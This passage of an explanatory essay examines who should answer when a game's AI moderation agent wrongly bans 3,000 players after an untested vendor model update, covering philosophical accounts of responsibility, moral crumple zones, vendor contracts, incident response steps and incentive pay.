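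Matthias replies in a footnote that statistics about how often lifts perform well don't guarantee against errors, so they don't settle who is responsible for one. He is right about blame for a single mistake, because a data scientist who chose a sensible threshold did nothing wrong when an expected error occurred. But the banned player still needs an explanation and their account back, and neither depends on finding someone to blame.

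In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further and argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. By "responsible" he means that they must answer for a harm, which includes giving their reasons, acknowledging their part and assuring the victim that they took care. In his view, anyone who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against it must answer for it, even if they did everything right. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should punish the driver, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him.

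Kiener adds that each person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. The vendor's engineer, the manager who cancelled the test and the head of risk would therefore each owe a full answer for the 3,000 bans, though those who contributed more would have a stronger obligation to give it. Most philosophers don't accept this kind of responsibility without fault. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the lorry driver has nothing to answer for because the accident didn't reflect his judgement.

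Whoever is right, Kiener identifies a practical problem, which is that when many people owe a player an answer, each can send the player to somebody else. A company can solve this by naming one accountable owner to collect the answers and give them to the player.

Some philosophers think a gap would do little damage even if it existed. Champagne (2025) attributes this view to Peter Königs and questions whether it is tenable. The Cambridge chapter makes a related argument about a work platform that wrongly blocks someone's account. Nobody needs to be punished if a programmer can stop this from happening again. That is true, but somebody still has to order and pay for the repair, which doesn't give the worker back the lost jobs.

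### The moderator who approves 300 cases an hour

Blame can also fall on a person who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks. Her second example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring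 automated aircraft. They reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. Journalists focused on the pilots and wrote much less about the sensors, which Airbus already knew were faulty and had begun to replace on other planes.

When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Elish accepts that operators in such cases may have made mistakes, but argues that the people who designed and managed the systems had at least as much control and received less of the blame.

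A moderator who approves 300 AI recommendations an hour is in a similar position, with 12 seconds for each. If the evidence in each case is a one-minute recording, she can hear at most 60 an hour, so she has to approve at least 240 cases without listening to the evidence. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, she will approve about 12 wrongful penalties an hour even if she catches every mistake in the recordings she hears, and the log will show her name beside each of them.

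Porter, Ryan and Habli describe keeping a person "in-the-loop" as one practical answer to a responsibility gap, but warn that this person may then unfairly take the blame for failures of the whole system.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press and the courts blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause, and because the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned. The moderator is more exposed to blame than the technicians were, because she had a "reject" button and it looks as if she could have used it.

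Elish relies on a few famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so her work doesn't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Some moderators are careless. A company can test whether a moderator was careless by giving the same cases, at the same pace, to several others. If most of them approve the same wrongful penalties, the pace is the problem, but if most reject them, the company has a reason to talk to the original moderator.

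### If the launch team answers

Under this rule, the executive producer and the product team that launched the agent in March would answer for the bans. The rule encourages careful launches, because a team that knows it will answer for every later mistake has good reason to ask before launch what happens when the vendor changes the model.

But the team had control in March, and the update came months later. By then some of its members may be working on another game, with no access to the agent's settings. Other people cancelled the test and raised the cap, but the rule wouldn't hold them accountable. It also encourages excessive caution, because a producer who will always be accountable for an agent's mistakes, but gets little credit for the abuse it stops, may never launch one.

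A time limit would remove much of this unfairness. The launch team could answer for the agent's mistakes during the first 90 days, then hand the agent over to the safety team in writing, with a list of every automatic setting and cap. The safety team would have a reason to read the list carefully before signing, because it would answer for later mistakes.

### If the owner of the failed component answers

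It seems fairer to hold responsible the person who was in charge of the part that failed. That person usually knows how to fix it, and this also gives everyone a reason to look after their own part.

It is hard to decide which part failed, because every component did what its owner had set it up to do and the harm came from the combination. The vendor can show that the new model is more accurate than the old one on the vendor's own tests. The threshold of 0.97 was right for the old model. The update software worked as intended, and the cap would have stopped the agent if it had reached 600 bans an hour. After the Instagram takeovers, Meta similarly blamed a separate code path rather than the recovery tool, Help Net Security reported.

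*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that when companies assemble agents from separate parts, nobody manufactures the combination, so no one party is clearly at fault. It adds that whoever tests a combination bears the cost, while everyone who uses the parts benefits. Unless testing is required, each party has a reason to leave it to the others. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that responsibility is even harder to assign when agents trigger one another's actions, because it is spread across owners, users and designers.

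The component rule also makes people defensive at the worst time. On Tuesday morning, each team can escape blame most quickly by proving that another team's part failed, and a team that finds a fault in its own part has a reason to keep quiet about it.

### If one executive answers for everything

The chief operating officer could instead answer for every automated penalty. Players, journalists and the board would know whom to ask, and nobody could refer them to someone else. The officer could also pay for a precaution that two teams have each left out of their budgets. This rule would also give every agent an owner. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners feared that agents would keep running with no clear human owner to hit the "kill switch".

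This approach is weak because the chief operating officer had probably never heard of the automatic updates. An executive who answers for 40,000 actions a day can't know the settings behind them and depends on what other people report. If the company dismisses this person after the incident, it will have blamed someone who had little control over the failure, and a successor will inherit the same cap and still lack the test. Teams may also become less careful when someone else always takes the blame.

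The table shows who would have had a reason to take each precaution in time.

| Precaution | Launch team answers | Component owner answers | One executive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse automatic updates | The launch team, if it thought of this in March | Possibly the engineers, though the updater worked correctly | The executive, if anyone mentioned the setting |
| Keep the nightly test | Nobody still involved | Nobody, because the test covers the vendor's part | The executive, who would bear the loss and could restore the budget |
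| Lower the cap after August | Nobody still involved | The head of risk | The executive, if told about it |
| Stop the agent during the night | Nobody on duty | Nobody, until the cause is known | The duty manager, if the executive demands it |

The executive rule covers the most precautions, but only if information reaches the executive. A company should therefore combine it with the responsibility chart. The chief operating officer answers to players and the board. The head of trust and safety answers to the chief operating officer for accepting an untested model, and the head of risk answers for the cap. Repairs begin before anyone has worked out the cause. The executive must also have the power to stop the agent and pay for improvements, since otherwise they can do little more than apologise for errors.

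### What a contract can shift to the vendor

According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, regulators argue that the company using an agent should be responsible for it, not the vendor of the model. The company can't use a contract with the vendor to transfer the legal duties it owes its players, who never signed that contract. Players will blame the game that banned them, and only the company can give their accounts back.

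A contract can shift some of the cost to the vendor. Suppose the incident costs the company $30,000 in support work, $45,000 in credit for the banned players, and $18,000 in lost sales because 300 of them leave. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one month's fee of $10,000, the company pays $83,000 of the $93,000 total.

The limit also affects how careful the vendor is. Suppose one untested update in five causes such an incident, and a proper test of each update would prevent this but cost the vendor $15,000. The expected loss from skipping the test is $18,600, so the test is worth doing. But the vendor's share of that loss is only $2,000, so it saves money by skipping the test. Testing would pay for itself only if the vendor's liability per incident were at least $75,000.

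If the vendor had to pay for everything, the company would have little reason to test for faults itself. Its own $500-a-month test would have exposed the new scoring at 2 a.m., after about 500 wrongful bans instead of 3,000. A small vendor may also be unable to pay a large claim. Sharing the cost gives both sides a reason to be careful.

Notice of changes is probably worth more than compensation. The contract could require 30 days' notice of any new version, sent to an address that several people read, and let the company refuse the new version and keep the old one for 90 days. Vendors may object that running several versions is expensive, and they need an exception for urgent security repairs. But the company also needs the old version after an incident, to find out which bans that version would not have made.

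The company should also have audit access, meaning the right to test the model on its own clips, see error rates for each language, and get the vendor's records within a day of an incident. The vendor can protect its trade secrets by letting an independent tester see the details.

These promises have to cover the whole supply chain. Bradshaw and Jackson note that Microsoft supplies its moderation tool, Community Sift, to other companies through resellers such as Keywords Studios. A reseller can give a game company 30 days' notice only if its own supplier gives it at least that much. Many vendors serve several games and social networks, so one bad update could ban innocent people on all of them at once. The contract should require the vendor to warn every customer as soon as one of them reports a fault.

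### When outsourcing the work means outsourcing policy

Contracts can divide the costs of a mistake, but they don't determine who decides what counts as one. *Seismic Shifts* (Jackson, Adler et al., 2023) quotes a former Meta employee who had worked on terrorism and violent extremism as saying, "If you let [contractors] make the calls for you, you've outsourced policy". Companies like contractors because they are quicker to hire than staff and easier to drop. But contractors work for many companies at once, and their judgements about what breaks a rule can set precedents that few people examine.

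The warning is one anonymous person's view and was about human contractors, but it applies at least as well to a vendor's model, which makes the same judgement thousands of times an hour. If the model scores trash talk between friends as harassment and the company bans everyone with a high score, the vendor has in effect decided that friends may not insult each other.

The same employee told Jackson and colleagues that companies "don't want responsibility" for these decisions and prefer to justify them with an outside assessment. That gives a company a motive to leave the decision to a vendor even when its own staff could make it. A manager can tell an angry player that "our safety partner" detected the violation and so avoid an awkward conversation about whether the rule is a good one.

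Still, a company can use outside knowledge without giving up control of its policy. Katie Harbath, formerly of Facebook, recalled that civil society groups had noticed white supremacists using a frog emoji as a coded symbol. The groups supplied this fact, and the platform could decide what to do about it. Jackson and colleagues think outside experts from universities and civil society are more accountable to the public than contractors, though some of their interviewees pointed out that civil society groups don't answer to the public either.

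A company could test whether it still controls its own policy by taking 100 cases in which players dispute the vendor's verdict. Its safety policy lead would decide the cases without seeing the model's scores, then ask the vendor to change the verdicts that were wrong. If the vendor can't or won't change them, and the company can't correct them with its own instructions or thresholds, the vendor is setting the policy.

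### What to do on Tuesday morning

1. **7:05, stop.** The operations manager on duty removes the agent's power to ban and switches to an older classifier that only issues warnings.
2. **7:15, preserve records.** Engineers copy the logs, settings and version numbers before anyone changes them, and tell the vendor to keep both versions of the model.
3. **By 9:00, restore accounts.** Player support lifts the wrongful bans, including those of players who haven't complained.
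4. **By noon, tell those affected.** Every wrongly banned player gets a message, and the company posts a public statement.
5. **By the end of the day, report to leadership.** The chief operating officer tells the chief executive and the board how many players the agent banned and how many are still waiting.
6. **Within two weeks, review the causes.** Someone from outside the teams involved leads the review.
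7. **At the end of the review, assign fixes.** Each has one owner and a date, and the board sees the list.

Saving records is an early step in responding to a wrong action because evidence disappears quickly. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* argues that harm from combined components can't be attributed to anyone without traceable records. If an engineer restores the old model before saving the settings, the company may never be able to prove what happened.

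Restoring all 3,400 accounts would also lift the bans on 400 players who did break the rules. Reviewing every case at three minutes each would take 170 hours. A quicker option is to run the recordings through the old model, lift the 3,000 bans it would not have made, and change the other 400 to mutes until people have reviewed them, which would take 20 hours.

Bradshaw and Jackson recount that in 2004 a glitch in Star Wars Galaxies, an online role-playing game, let some players counterfeit the game's currency, which then passed to people who didn't know it was fake. The moderators couldn't tell the counterfeiters from the unwitting holders, so they banned everyone who held any. When friends of the banned players protested in the game's spaceports, the moderators teleported them into outer space. Bradshaw and Jackson say such failures killed the game. That is probably too simple, since it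 stayed open until 2011, but treating the complaints as a new offence made things worse.

The message should tell players that they did nothing wrong and that the company has cleared their records. It should also state what they are getting back, briefly explain the mistake, and name the executive who answers for it. As in Kiener's account of the lorry driver, a short answer can be enough if it acknowledges the harm and shows that the company takes it seriously. An explanation such as "Our vendor had a technical issue" is inadequate because it doesn't do either of these things.

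**Reviewing causes without scapegoating.** The reviewers should ask what each person knew at the time and why the decision seemed reasonable. The head of risk forgot to lower a cap, but the company had also built a cap that stayed raised until someone lowered it. People will admit such things only if they won't lose their jobs for being honest. Someone who deleted logs or hid a known fault should still face discipline. Managers should also avoid naming a culprit in the first few days, when moral crumple zones tend to form, as Elish observes.

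The review also has to identify the choices people made about the agent's objectives and permissions, rather than conclude that the AI acted on its own. An essay published by AIhub warns that calling a failure "autonomous behavior" seems to explain it without identifying anyone responsible.

For the 3,000 bans, the list of fixes might look like this.

| Fix | Owner | Due | How the company checks it |
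|---|---|---|---|
| Block new versions until the company has tested them | Head of trust and safety | Before automatic bans resume | The vendor sends a trial update, and the old model stays in place |
| Lower the cap to 120 an hour, and make increases expire after 24 hours | Head of risk | Before automatic bans resume | A trial increase expires on time |
| Restart the nightly test, with an alarm for the duty manager | Head of engineering | One week | A deliberately altered model sets off the alarm |
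| Send vendor notices to a shared address | Purchasing manager | Two weeks | Someone answers a trial notice within a day |

The lower cap would have been the easiest protection to put in place. At 120 bans an hour, the agent could have banned at most 720 players by 7 a.m., about 635 of them wrongly.

### Should pay depend on wrongful actions?

The manager who cancelled the nightly test met a cost target and may have earned a bonus for it. Running the test for 15 years would have cost less than the $93,000 incident, but the manager's budget showed the saving while the loss appeared elsewhere. If targets cover only speed and cost, people will keep making decisions like this one.

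Suppose a team can run its AI in two ways for a month. The fast way penalises 10,000 players, 300 of them wrongly. The careful way adds a check that takes a few minutes and penalises 9,000 players, 90 of them wrongly. The fast way does better on any target for speed or volume. As in the earlier examples, each wrongful mute loses four points and each wrongful permanent ban loses 99, while each correct penalty gains one. For simplicity, this scoring ignores any abuse that happens during the extra minutes.

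| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct penalties | 9,700 | 8,910 |
| Wrongful penalties | 300 | 90 |
| Score if the penalty is a mute | 8,500 | 8,550 |
| Score if it is a permanent ban | −20,000 | 0 |

For mutes, the fast and careful ways are almost equal, so the company could reasonably choose either. For permanent bans, the fast way does enormous harm, while the careful way only breaks even. Under a target that ignores wrongful actions, the fast way would score better in both cases.

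Targets should therefore include wrongful actions, measured by another team's random audit. They should also include missed violations, because a team judged only on wrongful actions would score best by not enforcing the rules.

Small audits are too imprecise to decide anyone's pay. If auditors check 200 actions and find that 3% were wrong, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 5.4%, so a manager could gain or lose a bonus by luck. With 2,000 actions, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 percentage points either way. A yearly bonus based on a large sample is fairer than a quarterly bonus based on a small one.

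These targets suit the executives and managers who set thresholds, budgets and workloads much better than they suit moderators. Cutting the pay of the moderator with 12 seconds per case would punish her for a pace that somebody else chose. Rewarding accuracy may not help much, since a bonus made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Paying her for each completed case would be worse, because approving everything is the fastest way to finish.

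A company could instead pay bonuses for speed and savings only if the audited rate of wrongful actions stays below a limit. This rule is easy to explain, and it prevents a manager from offsetting thousands of wrongful bans with low spending. But a team far above the limit earns nothing for a small improvement, and a team just above it has a strong incentive to dispute the audit. Charging each wrongful action to the budget that benefits from automation avoids this cut-off. At $20 for each wrongful ban, the Tuesday incident would have cost that budget $60,000, giving the manager a reason to keep the test.

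Executives shouldn't lose money merely for reporting an incident, because they might then not report the next one. It is better to base part of their pay on how quickly they restored accounts and whether they completed the fixes on time. Executives who hide an incident should lose their whole bonus.
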